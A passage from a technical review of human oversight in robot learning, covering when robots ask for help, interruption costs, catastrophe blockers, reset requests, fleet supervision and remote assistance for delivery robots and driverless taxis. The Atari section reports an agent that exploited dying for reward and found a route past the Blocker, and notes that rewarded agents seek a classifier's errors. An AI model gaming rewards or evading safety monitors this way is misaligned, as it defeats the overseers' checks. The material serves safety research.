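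A second experiment with 100 people tested whether a robot can use this knowledge. The robot met each person 20 times and chose when to ask for help, updating its estimate of the person's helpfulness after each reply. With the full model, it asked 7.8 times on average and received help 3.8 times. When it ignored differences between people, it asked 9.6 times and received help 3.3 times. When it ignored how busy people were and how often it had asked, it asked 10.4 times and received help 3.5 times. About half of its requests succeeded with the full model, compared with a third in the other two cases. However, the full model leads the robot to ask helpful people more often, and Nanavati and colleagues warn that this could burden women disproportionately.

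These rates probably don't carry over to Spot's supervisors, who had agreed to look after it, unlike the office bystanders. But the CSIRO policy has no input for how busy the supervisor is, and its reward treats an unanswered alert as correct if the robot stays stuck. That makes sense if the supervisor missed the alert, but if they are too busy to respond, it rewards the robot for continuing to ask. A more complete policy would multiply the benefit of help by the chance of getting it. At a 24% chance of a response, for example, help worth 7.7 square meters has an expected value of 1.8 square meters.

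### The cost to the person's other work

Interruptions may burden people without slowing their work. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke had 48 people answer emails as a company's personnel manager, with and without questions from their boss every two minutes or so. Excluding the time spent on the questions, people finished the emails in about 20.5 minutes with interruptions and 22.8 without, and they made no more errors. They wrote slightly shorter emails and apparently worked faster to make up for the time they expected to lose. But their stress ratings rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and frustration rose from 4.7 to about 6.5. A burden formula based only on switches and time in control would leave out this added stress and frustration.

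Spot's supervisors received alerts more often than that, about once every 56 seconds with the learned policy, and still reported less workload than without alerts. The results probably differ because the email writers had no monitoring work for the questions to reduce. For someone who isn't responsible for the robot, alerts at this rate would probably just be a burden.

People also need time to resume their work after an interruption. In *Multitasking with Alexa* (2019), participants needed 5.6 seconds to resume rewording a text and 3.6 seconds to resume copying one. *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning* reports 4.2 seconds after long interruptions of a step-by-step task and 2.1 seconds after short ones. If checking objects is similar, supervisors would have spent between 13 and 35 seconds per session resuming work after the six or so alerts that the learned policy avoided, or at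 most 6% of the session. This saving is modest, which suggests that most of the benefit for Spot's supervisors came from something other than faster resumption.

The timing of an interruption matters too. *Opportune moments for task interruptions* (Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people resumed a task more easily when interrupted between steps rather than during one. In the paper's own experiment, 48 students worked through a fixed sequence of six short steps. Interruptions before the third step did more harm than interruptions before the second or before the fourth, which began the second half of the sequence. A robot could therefore delay a non-urgent alert for a few seconds until its supervisor has finished with the current picture.

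Returning to the robot may be harder than returning to the picture, because the picture hasn't changed in the meantime. In *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* (Labonté and Vachon, 2021), 110 people tried to keep track of five targets among 12 moving dots. In some trials, the dots disappeared and kept moving unseen while people checked sums for 5, 15 or 30 seconds. After 30 seconds, people picked out an average of 2.5 of the five targets, compared with the 2.1 expected from guessing. They also took longer to begin choosing after longer interruptions.

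After the two longer interruptions, people who were good at finding a shape among similar ones resumed faster, while those with a better working memory did not. This suggests that after a longer absence, people work out the situation again from what they see. An alert could help them by showing where the robot is stuck and what it has already tried. The threshold rule's alerts contained only a generic request to step in, so supervisors had to find the problem on the map themselves.

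## Stopping actions that cannot be undone: blocking and calls for a reset

When a supervisor needs a few seconds to work out where a robot is stuck, the delay usually wastes only those seconds. But if the robot is about to push a glass off a table, a person or a program has to block the push before it happens, because nobody can repair the broken glass. If the robot knocks a wooden peg onto the floor, a call for help is still useful afterwards, because a person can pick up the peg even though the robot can't reach it.

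### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In 2017, agents learned Atari games by trial and error over millions of frames, and nobody minded how often they died. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether an agent could learn a game without ever making certain mistakes. An agent without prior knowledge finds out that an action is bad only by trying it or something similar, so a person has to stop it the first time. The researchers called an action catastrophic if the supervisor considered it unacceptable even at the start of training. Their method works as follows:

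1. A new agent plays the game in slow motion while a person checks each action before it takes effect.
2. If the action is catastrophic, the person blocks it. The program carries out a safe action instead and gives the agent a penalty.
3. The program records every proposed action, the state in which the agent proposed it, and whether the person blocked it.
4. After about 4.5 hours, a neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate the person's decisions.
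5. The Blocker replaces the person, and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Each game had one kind of catastrophe, which was avoidable until just before it happened. The two researchers who supervised therefore didn't need to play well.

| Game | Catastrophe | Safe action | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle gets close to the bottom of the screen | Move up | No catastrophes |
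| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same move without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | The agent chooses again | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

Without supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also stopped every attempt by other agents to enter the forbidden zone, including those by an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering it.

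In Road Runner, the agent could gain points by dying at the right moment, because this let it repeat the first level, where it scored more than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote, the character that chases it. The Blocker probably failed to recognize the danger because this position looked unlike the others. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels. The retrained Blocker cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which still amounts to about 1,600 deaths in 16 million frames.

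A Blocker's accuracy on recorded data can be misleading. If a catastrophe brings reward, a learning agent will in effect search for the cases that the Blocker gets wrong, and the recordings were made before the agent found them.

The Blocker also has to stay in place after the agent has learned the game. Even after mastering Pong, the agent with a Blocker attempted about 12 catastrophes per 1,000 episodes. The rate fell to 3 when the researchers switched off further learning, and to zero when they also removed the randomness from the agent's choices. Apparently, continued training made the agent forget what it had learned about the danger. The researchers also trained agents without a Blocker that received large penalties for catastrophes, and these agents never completely stopped causing them.

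### How the human time grows

Saunders and colleagues estimated the supervisor's time as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of the agent trying to enter the forbidden zone took about 4.4 hours, at 0.8 seconds per observation and 166 observations per attempt. Attempts were this frequent because the untrained agent kept heading for the zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, it made only about one attempt in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would have taken 110 days. A safer agent thus makes it harder to train a Blocker, although the agent may still need one.

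Dangers that appear late in a game also require a lot of human supervision. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge to fall from, and the researchers estimated that supervising it would take a year or more.

Blocking can hide dangers from the supervisor. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left, and once the person had stopped it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed beyond that barrier and rarely came near the other two. Waiting for examples at those two would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers started some episodes in the middle or on the right. This is easy in a game, but with a real robot someone would have to set up the dangerous situations deliberately. The researchers also suggested letting the person rest while the agent is in familiar territory, as long as the rule for calling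 them back never misses a new kind of catastrophe.

### Calling for a reset

If a person can repair the damage, the agent can call for help after the mistake. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, developed a method for this called PAINT. They define a state as irreversible if the agent can't get back from it to the states in which it starts. PAINT works as follows:

1. While the agent practices, a classifier estimates the probability that its current state is reversible.
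2. If the estimate falls below 0.5, the agent usually takes a few hundred random actions, which supply more examples of irreversible states, and then requests a reset.
3. The person restores the scene and labels the states since the last reset as reversible or irreversible.
4. The classifier trains on all the labels so far. The agent's Q-function gives every action that leads to an irreversible state a value below that of any other action, so the agent learns to avoid such states.

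The person doesn't have to label every state. Once the robot can no longer bring the peg back within reach, the peg stays lost until the reset, so each recording has at most one boundary between recoverable and lost states. The program finds this boundary by repeatedly halving the recording. In a recording of 25,000 steps, the person first checks step 12,500. If the peg is lost there, the boundary lies in the first half, and the next check is at step 6,250. Fifteen checks are enough, because halving 25,000 steps 15 times leaves less than one step.

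Xie and colleagues tested PAINT in four simulated tasks:

| Task | Irreversible state | Labels | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a maze | In a trench | 3,260 | Every 500 steps |
| Moving a mug to a goal | Mug outside the boundary | 1,021 | 80 |
| Inserting a peg | Peg off the table | 2,083 | 124 |
| Running at a set speed | Runner on its back | 8,748 | About 750 |

Methods that label every state would have needed 200,000 labels in the maze and 3 million in the running task. In the mug and peg tasks, PAINT requested a reset about once every 25,000 steps and needed up to 15 times fewer interventions than earlier methods. One earlier method, Leave No Trace, trains a second policy to return to the start and requests a reset whenever that policy fails, even if the object is still within reach. Another method, which had no rule for requesting help, used only 10 resets but made little progress.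 In the running task, PAINT needed about as many resets as a version that received a label at every step showing whether the runner had fallen over.

The experiments involved no real robots. In the mug task, the agent was also given 100 demonstrations and 1,000 examples of irreversible states at the start. A person would have to judge from a recording whether a mug was still within reach, and one wrong answer early in the search can leave a long stretch of the recording mislabeled. Xie and colleagues simulated such errors in the maze by making a fifth of the answers wrong in certain regions. To compensate, the program took a majority vote over 10 neighboring states. The agent then succeeded 60% of the time when the errors made trenches look reversible, and 80% when they made safe ground near the trenches look irreversible.

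Asking fewer questions would leave less room for error. In the maze, the program needed fewer than 100 labels when it asked only about states where the classifier's predictions were uncertain. Any count of human effort should still include these labels. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that takeovers can become rarer while the total work of oversight grows, because people spend more time labeling, correcting and checking.

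### The cost of false alarms and misses

Both methods turn a probability into a decision, so both need a threshold. Let p be the probability that an action is fatal, M the cost of letting a fatal action through, and F the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking pays when p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means when

p > F / (F + M).

If letting a fatal action through is 100 times as bad as blocking a safe one, the program should block any action with more than about a 1% chance of being fatal.

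Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are fatal, and a classifier estimates the probability that each is fatal. The table shows the total loss at three thresholds, with one false alarm counted as one unit.

| Block if p is above | Harmless actions blocked | Fatal actions missed | Cost if M = 1 | Cost if M = 10 | Cost if M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 102 | 1,002 |
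| 0.1 | 32 | 2 | 34 | 52 | 232 |
| 0.01 | 130 | 0 | 130 | 130 | 130 |

The best threshold is 0.5 if a miss and a needless interruption are equally bad, 0.1 if a miss is 10 times as bad, and 0.01 if it is 100 times as bad. The strictest threshold is probably right for a broken glass. For a peg on the floor, 130 needless interruptions may be worse than having to pick up the peg a few times.

The Atari researchers followed this reasoning when they chose their threshold. It can start so low that the Blocker stops many harmless actions, and then rise until the agent can learn the game. PAINT can use a threshold of 0.5 because the classifier checks again at the next step, so a missed call for a reset mostly wastes practice time. Xie and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that 0.5 worked well in all the tasks they tested, while high values such as 0.9 sometimes did worse.

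The harm from a false alarm depends on where it occurs. PAINT's classifier wrongly treated most of the maze away from the route to the goal as irreversible, which did no harm and even reduced exploration. The same error at the only gap in a wall would have stopped the agent from reaching the goal. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) notes that existing methods don't account for the full burden of a practice attempt, including robot time, wear and human attention, when choosing what a robot should practice next.

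The probability of a miss is also uncertain. Even if a classifier catches all 20 fatal actions in a test, its true miss rate could be as high as one in seven, at 95% confidence. An agent that gains reward by getting past the classifier, like the one in Road Runner, could raise the rate further.

### Avoiding the call for help

Several newer methods try to prevent failures that would require a person to step in. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict these failures a few steps ahead. Examples include a ball rolling out of bounds or a fragile object hitting a wall. If the predicted risk is too high, a separate recovery policy takes over. This protection reduced failures by an average of 43.6% in four simulated tasks and 73.1% in three tasks with a real robot arm, compared with the same learning algorithm without it. The real-robot figure counts the steps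 spent in failure during 50 training episodes per task, so the number of separate incidents may have fallen by a different amount.

The protection took 30 to 60 minutes of human preparation per task. People spent part of that time deliberately steering the robot into failures, which provided the rare examples that the Atari supervisors had to wait for. This is reasonable when a failure only means that someone has to fetch a ball, but harder to justify if every example breaks something. In simulation, between about 880 and 3,390 episodes per task still ended in failure over a million training steps.

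Preventing irreversible failures may be only part of a supervisor's work. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of reducing human control in five real tasks, such as inserting a memory module and folding a towel. With ordinary human-in-the-loop training, a person controlled the robot for 34.3% of the steps. Adding Failure-Aware RL lowered this to 24.6%. The paper's own method, which steps in when estimated progress stalls or reverses, lowered it to 14.6%. Apparently many takeovers in these tasks dealt with attempts that were not making progress but had done no lasting damage.

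### Saving resets for unrecoverable scenes

When a reset is unavoidable, resetting at the right moment matters more than resetting on a regular schedule. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CRONOS*, trained large pretrained robot policies in simulated scenes where each pick-and-place task starts with the objects wherever the previous task left them. With a reset only after every 32 tasks, objects drifted out of reach and one policy succeeded just 14% of the time. When the program also reset the scene whenever an object had fallen off the table or moved out of reach, the success rate rose to 64%, close to the 65% the policy reached with a reset after every task.

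Wu and colleagues also tried training the policy to put objects back, as some earlier methods do. This worked no better than the regular schedule, because putting objects back was as hard to learn as the original tasks and could itself send them out of reach. Resetting only unrecoverable scenes also did best when every method was limited to 1,000 resets. But the program read the objects' positions from the simulator. A real robot would have to recognize a lost object from its cameras, perhaps with a classifier like PAINT's.

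### Asking before an unfamiliar action

Asking for help is useless once an agent has done damage that nobody can repair. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with two actions that look equally promising, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent can't learn which is which by trial and error before it is too late, but it can ask a mentor who knows.

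When their agent reaches a state too different from those it knows, it asks the mentor what to do. They prove that the number of questions and the agent's total shortfall compared with the mentor both grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient without resets. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar ones. The guarantee also weakens quickly as more numbers are needed to describe a state, and a robot's camera image contains thousands. Halving the guaranteed average shortfall takes roughly 16 times as many steps if one number describes the state, but about 4 million times as many if it takes 10.

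In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) describe an agent whose mentor only has to know a safe action, whereas the Atari supervisor had to recognize every catastrophic one. The agent treats a huge loss as possible, although its real rewards are never negative. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls below a threshold. The proof concerns an idealized agent that no computer can run exactly. The guarantee covers only actions that the mentors themselves avoid, and the mentors do all the deliberate exploring.

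## Many robots, few people: Fleet-DAgger and remote operation

An agent can hand control to a mentor only if a mentor is free. When a few people look after many robots, helping one robot leaves others waiting, so the system must work out which robot would gain most from the next free person, as well as which robots need help.

Suppose one robot has jammed a ring and another has dropped its peg on the floor. Freeing the ring takes 2 minutes and raises the first robot's chance of success from 70% to 95%. Putting the peg back takes half a minute and raises the second robot's chance from zero to 70%. Each minute of help adds 0.25 / 2 = 0.125 expected successes for the ring and 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4 for the peg, so the person should start with the peg. But picking up the peg produces no training data, whereas a good correction of the jam might help every robot in the fleet avoid the same problem later.

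### How Fleet-DAgger assigns supervisors

*Fleet-DAgger*, by some of the researchers behind ThriftyDAgger, studies this problem for N robots and M supervisors, where N is much larger than M. All the robots do the same task with the same policy, each in its own workspace. A supervisor helps one robot at a time, either by steering it or by giving it a hard reset, which it needs when it can't make further progress by itself, for example because it has fallen over. The policy keeps training on the supervisors' actions, so correcting one robot can improve all of them.

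At every step, a program assigns the supervisors as follows:

1. It gives each robot a priority score of zero or more.
2. A supervisor who is performing a hard reset finishes it, and one who is steering a robot continues for at least a minimum number of steps.
3. After that, the supervisor stays if the robot still has high priority.
4. Each free supervisor goes to the robot with the highest score that nobody is helping.
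5. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if a supervisor is free.

The minimum time keeps supervisors from jumping between robots with similar scores. The rule doesn't specify how to calculate the scores, so it can work with most of the earlier gates. Fleet-DAgger adapts EnsembleDAgger by giving priority to robots with high uncertainty. It adapts ThriftyDAgger by combining its novelty and risk estimates into one number so that robots can be ranked. In both versions, robots that need a hard reset come last.

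### Return on human effort

To compare scoring rules, the researchers defined the return on human effort as

(M / N) × (total reward of all robots) / (1 + total human time).

The experiments gave a robot a reward of 1 for each completed task and measured human time in units of 100 steps. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when nobody helps. Without it, the formula would be the average reward per robot divided by the average working time per supervisor.

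Suppose 10 robots and two supervisors work for 1,000 steps. Under one allocation, the supervisors spend nearly all their time standing fallen robots back up. They work for 1,900 steps in total, the robots complete 40 tasks, and the return is 0.2 × 40 / (1 + 19) = 0.4. Under another, the supervisors teach the policy first and have less to do later. They work for 1,400 steps in total, the robots complete 60 tasks, and the return is 0.2 × 60 / (1 + 14) = 0.8.

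Like the earlier burden formula, this measure can give the best score when humans don't help. If the supervisors in the example did nothing and the robots completed only 10 tasks, the return would be 0.2 × 10 / 1 = 2, the highest in the example. Readers therefore need to consider the return alongside the number of completed tasks, which the researchers also report.

### Stuck, uncertain or at risk

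The researchers' own scoring rule is called C.U.R., for constraint, uncertainty and risk. It ranks robots in this order:

- **Constraint:** robots that need a hard reset, because they achieve nothing until they get one.
- **Uncertainty:** robots whose networks disagree about the next action, because a correction there teaches the policy something new.
- **Risk:** robots that are likely to get stuck soon, because steering them to safety may avoid a hard reset.

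As in ThriftyDAgger, a Q-function estimates the risk, but here it learns from examples of robots getting stuck.

At the start of training, however, C.U.R. gives stuck robots a score of zero and leaves them idle while the supervisors steer a smaller number of robots. In simulation, 100 humanoid robots running a policy trained only on recorded demonstrations needed 11,925 hard resets in 10,000 steps. At five steps per reset, this took up about 60% of the time of 10 supervisors, and the robots completed no tasks. Resetting robots with such a policy mostly gives them another chance to fall, whereas steering them produces data that can improve the policy. Once the policy has improved, a reset robot is more likely to do something useful.

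The length of this initial period has to be chosen for each task. The researchers set it to 250 steps for a four-legged robot, 1,000 for the humanoid and 2,500 for a robot hand. When they removed the period, C.U.R. completed fewer tasks and had a lower return in all three cases.

### A hundred simulated robots

The main experiments had 100 robots and 10 supervisors, which were trained programs. The humanoid and the four-legged robot, an ANYmal, had to walk without falling, and the hand had to manipulate a cube without dropping it. Every policy started from 5,000 recorded actions and then learned for 10,000 steps, and the researchers averaged the results over three runs.

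During training, C.U.R. completed more tasks and had a higher return on human effort than every alternative on all three tasks. The abstract of *Fleet-DAgger* reports a gain in return of up to 8.8 times, without naming the task or the comparison method. The largest gain was probably on one of the walking tasks, since C.U.R.'s lead was smaller on the hand task. C.U.R. also needed more hard resets than the alternatives on the hand task. The researchers suspect that this task was too hard to learn in the time available, so prompt resets only gave the robots more chances to drop the cube.

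After training, the researchers ran the finished policies for another 10,000 steps, during which supervisors only performed hard resets. The table shows how many tasks the 100 robots completed. The random rule picked robots by chance but used about as much human time in training as C.U.R. The ThriftyDAgger version needs a task with a goal state, so it ran only on the hand task.

| Rule during training | Humanoid | ANYmal | Hand |
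|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and resets only | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| Random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| EnsembleDAgger version | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| ThriftyDAgger version | – | – | 4,296 |
| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
| Supervisor program in control | 894 | 293 | 21,609 |

The random rule trained a surprisingly good policy, which came close to C.U.R.'s with the humanoid and beat it with the hand. Choosing the right robot to help therefore seems to affect the fleet's performance during training more than it affects what the policy learns. With the hand, supervisors under C.U.R. probably spent much of their time on dropped cubes, which added nothing to the training data.

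The researchers also varied the number of supervisors for 100 robots. With only one, robots got stuck faster than the supervisor could reset them. On the walking tasks, 25 supervisors achieved about as much as 50, and the return on human effort was highest with 10. With the hand, having more than five supervisors made little difference.

The experiments assumed that a simulated supervisor can move to another robot without delay and understand its situation immediately, which a person can't do. Each supervisor had to steer for at least five steps, which in a walking simulation is typically a fraction of a second. Minimums of 20 steps or more lowered the return, partly because supervisors kept steering when the robot no longer needed it. A person who takes several seconds to see what is wrong would have to stay with the robot for much longer than five steps, so the best minimum for people is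 probably quite different.

### Four real arms and two people

In the physical test, four robot arms each pushed a cube to a goal on a small square board, and two people shared the supervision. The arms were in two places half a mile apart. At each step, the policy used an overhead camera image to choose one of four pushes. When a supervisor took over, they chose the push with a keyboard over the internet. If the cube hit the edge or went out of reach, someone had to move it by hand. Each method ran three times for 250 steps.

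C.U.R. again completed the most tasks with the fewest hard resets and the least idle time, but only by a small margin. The researchers suggest that the margin may be small because risk is harder to estimate from camera images than from the exact positions a simulator provides, and because people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes. Those arbitrary choices can make the policy uncertain, so that a supervisor is sent to help when any push would do. The two operators were members of the research team, so the test doesn't show how well others would cope with being moved from robot to robot.

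### Fan-out and waiting time

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can manage the "fan-out". A simple estimate compares how long a robot can work alone with how long a person takes to help it. If a robot works for an average of 19 minutes between requests and each request takes one minute, it needs a person for one minute in 20, so 20 robots would fully occupy one person.

But 20 robots don't take turns neatly. Sometimes three ask for help at once, and sometimes none does. The table shows what happens with a single supervisor in a standard queueing model, in which the working times and the helping times both vary at random around these averages. (Formally, both are exponentially distributed.)

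| Robots | Average wait before help starts | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Robots at work on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 seconds | 25% | 4.7 |
| 10 | 41 seconds | 48% | 9.2 |
| 15 | 1.5 minutes | 70% | 13.2 |
| 20 | 3.1 minutes | 87% | 16.5 |
| 25 | 5.9 minutes | 96% | 18.3 |
| 30 | 10.1 minutes | Over 99% | 18.9 |

Going from 5 to 10 robots adds 4.5 working robots, but going from 25 to 30 adds only 0.6, because nearly all the extra robots wait in the queue. Waiting becomes a problem long before the supervisor is fully occupied. At 15 robots, the supervisor is free 30% of the time, yet the average robot waits longer for help to begin than the help itself takes. A sensible fan-out therefore depends on how much harm waiting does, since a three-minute wait is acceptable for a robot that has dropped a peg but not for a car blocking a lane.

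Sharing supervisors shortens the wait. If two people each look after 10 robots, the average wait is 41 seconds. If they share all 20, it falls to about 15 seconds, because nobody sits idle while a robot waits in the other person's queue. This assumes either person can help any robot equally well. Better policies raise the fan-out by making requests rarer, and better displays raise it by making each request quicker to handle, whereas a priority rule mainly determines which robots wait.

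A program can also help people choose which robot to assist. *Fleet-DAgger* describes earlier work in which a program learned from a person supervising four robots, then helped that person supervise 12. Without such support, adding robots can overload a supervisor even before the queue of robots waiting for help does, as ThriftyDAgger's study showed when people watched three arms at once.

### Delivery robots in Seoul

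Some companies already run fleets this way. The South Korean company Woowa Brothers, which runs the food delivery platform Baemin, uses robots to deliver groceries in Seoul's Gangnam district. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports the company's December 2026 announcement that the robots had driven 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. The figure comes from the company, not an independent study, and it measures distance, not journeys as the headline says.

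One remote operator at Woowa Brothers can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three when the service began in February 2025. The company credits a change in its monitoring system, which now assigns operators a specific task when a robot needs help, whereas they used to watch every robot continuously. This is in effect a move from human gating to robot gating. Interventions per delivery also fell to about an eighth of their initial level.

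The fleet has only a little over 20 robots, so the figure shows that one person can cover the present fleet, but not how many more robots they could manage. Most of the robots also seem to stand still most of the time. The fleet drives about 7,000 kilometers a month and operates 14 hours a day, which is about 0.8 kilometers per hour for each of 20 robots. If a robot moves at 5 kilometers an hour, only three or four of the 20 are moving at any moment, on average.

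Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, writes that remote staff steer the Seoul robots through every crosswalk and jam, but gives no source. The interventions could plausibly cluster at difficult spots, but Lee's report doesn't give their locations, and the published figures don't show such a pattern. The deliveries also involve people other than remote operators. Cheon (2026), in *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, did fieldwork in two districts of Seoul and concluded that every successful robot delivery depends on human labor and on coordination with regulators.

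### Why a share of distance says so little

On a 2-kilometer delivery trip, 0.8% is 16 meters, roughly the width of a large street. A robot could drive 99.2% of the distance alone and still need a person's help to cross one road on every trip. It could also complete nine trips out of 10 without help and need a person for 160 meters on the tenth, in which case it would need help only one-tenth as often.

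Across the whole fleet, the remaining 0.8% comes to about 56 kilometers a month. If a typical intervention covers 5 meters, there are about 11,200 of them a month, or one every two and a quarter minutes of service. If it covers 100 meters, there are about 560, or one every 45 minutes. An operator could do other work between calls at the lower rate, but hardly at the higher one. The distance doesn't include interventions that involve no driving, such as telling a waiting robot that it may cross, or reflect the time robots spend waiting for an answer.

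Remote staff intervene an eighth as often per delivery as they did at launch, but they probably step in more than 10 times as often each month because there are far more deliveries. The monthly distance has risen more than 100-fold from 56 kilometers at launch, while the distance per order has grown by only about 17%, so the number of deliveries must have grown by a factor of roughly 100. Rojas reports another relative figure for Serve Robotics, a US company with more than 2,000 delivery robots, whose new software cut interventions by a third. Nobody can work out from this how many operators the robots need without knowing how often people intervened before.

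### Driverless taxis

For driverless taxis, the share of distance driven autonomously can be 100% however often the cars request help. At Waymo, the largest US operator covered here, remote staff give advice but don't drive, so all of the distance counts as autonomous. For example, they may suggest a path around an obstacle, which the car's software can accept or reject.

According to Waymo (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026. The company had 3,000 vehicles, which gave more than 400,000 rides and drove more than 4 million miles a week. That is about 43 vehicles per agent and 34 rides per agent per hour. This ratio only loosely limits how many requests the agents can answer. If each answer takes 30 seconds, agents who are busy half the time answer about 1.8 requests per ride, and agents who are busy a tenth of the time answer about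 one request for every three rides.

US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their staff intervene, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Aurora, which has driverless trucks, replied that the frequency varies (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo called the raw number of requests immaterial and kept its rates and its ratio of operators to vehicles confidential.

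Waymo has a point that a count of all requests would exaggerate how much its cars depend on people. The cars may request context even when they can proceed confidently, and in most cases a car resolves the question before an agent answers. But the company could also report how many requests agents answer and how many of the answers change the car's plan, which the senator had asked for. Together with the time per answer, these numbers would show how much work the cars create for people. Motional, another driverless taxi company, gave only a breakdown by type. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. The change in share shows that the cars got better at driving around obstacles relative to other problems, but not whether they now request help less often.

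The companies organize their queues much as Fleet-DAgger does. Waymo's agents wait in a shared pool instead of watching particular cars. They answer a request within seconds, then return to the pool. Unlike the simulated supervisors, who were interchangeable, each agent answers only the types of request they are certified for, and a specialized US team deals with collisions. Tesla's operators also work from a queue of requests. As a last resort, they can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour, so Tesla may need longer takeovers as well. Zoox tracks in real time how busy its remote staff are. If they have too much to do, it can bring in more people, move requests to another center or reduce the number of taxis available. Reducing the number of taxis moves Zoox back up the table in the queueing example, toward shorter waits.

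All these services depend on cars that stay safe while they wait for help. The companies say their cars can stop or pull over without remote help and reject unsafe advice. Waymo reports a median signal delay of 150 milliseconds to or from its US centers and 250 milliseconds for its centers in the Philippines. A full answer takes seconds, so most of the delay comes from finding a free agent and the agent's thinking, not the connection.

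Fast answers can also be wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote operator gave it incorrect information, which the car did not reject. An operator from a shared pool has usually not seen what led up to the request. Fan-out and return on human effort improve when operators answer quickly, but a mistake lowers these measures only if it shows up in the measured reward.

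## What an agent learns from being interrupted

An intervention may last only a few seconds, but its recording can influence the policy for as long as training continues. What the policy learns depends on how the training program treats the steps before, during and after the takeover. HG-DAgger uses only the supervisor's actions. Newer methods also use the robot's actions, but they interpret takeovers differently from one another.

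We can compare them using one attempt at the ring task. The arm reaches the cylinder by step 40. At step 41 it tilts the ring, which jams, and the arm keeps pushing on it until step 60. The supervisor then takes over, lifting and levelling the ring from step 61 to step 80. The policy resumes at step 81 and completes the task at step 100. If the arm had started lowering the ring cleanly at step 41, it would have finished at step 60.

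### Sirius: changing what counts in training

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, introduced Sirius, which stays close to behavior cloning but gives the recorded steps different weights. It sorts them into four classes: full demonstrations, corrections by the supervisor, the robot's last 15 steps before each takeover, and the robot's other steps. Let P(c) be the share of class c in the data and P\*(c) the share it should have in training. Each step then has the weight

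w = P\*(c) / P(c),

and training minimizes the average of −w × log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action a in state s.

The target share, P\*, is one half for corrections and zero for the steps just before a takeover. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the robot's other steps make up the rest. Suppose the data consist of 20% demonstrations, 10% corrections, 10% steps just before takeovers and 60% other robot steps. Dividing each target share by the original share gives weights of 1, 5, 0 and 0.5, respectively. A lifting movement in a correction at step 70 then counts ten times as much as the robot's approach movement at step 20, and the pushes just before the takeover, from step 46 to step 60, don't count.

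The 15 steps correspond to about two seconds, the average reaction time Liu and colleagues observed in their operator. In the ring example the supervisor reacted after 20 steps, so the tilt at step 41 falls outside the window, a weakness Sirius shares with EIL. The tilt keeps a weight of 0.5, and the policy learns to copy it.

After three rounds on two simulated and two real tasks, Sirius's policies had a success rate 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than the best earlier methods. The strongest of these methods also gave corrections extra weight, but it did not treat the steps before a takeover as a separate class. The real-robot figures come from one training run per method and 32 test attempts, and each task had a single operator. In simulation, the success rate fell when any class lost its special weight, or when corrections received much more or much less than half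 of the total weight.

Liu and colleagues also tried to save storage by keeping only the 500 attempts with the most interventions, out of more than 3,000 on one simulated task and 1,600 on the other. Policies trained on these attempts did as well as or better than those trained on all of them, and training converged twice as fast. Attempts that went smoothly apparently added little that the policy had not already learned.

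However, even a weight of zero only stops the policy from copying the downward pushes and doesn't train it to avoid them.

### RLIF: a penalty for needing help

RLIF supplies that reason through reinforcement learning. Its only reward is

r = −1 on the last step before a takeover, and 0 on every other step.

A network called a critic estimates the Q-function. Training moves its output Q(s, a) toward

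r + γ × Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy would choose there, and γ is the discount, here taken to be 0.99. In the ring example, the push at step 60 earns −1. The penalty spreads back through the earlier steps and reaches the tilt at step 41 as −0.99¹⁹, or −0.83. A clean descent brings no takeover and has a value of 0, so the agent learns to prefer it. The supervisor reacted late and never demonstrated a clean descent, but the penalty still reaches the original mistake.

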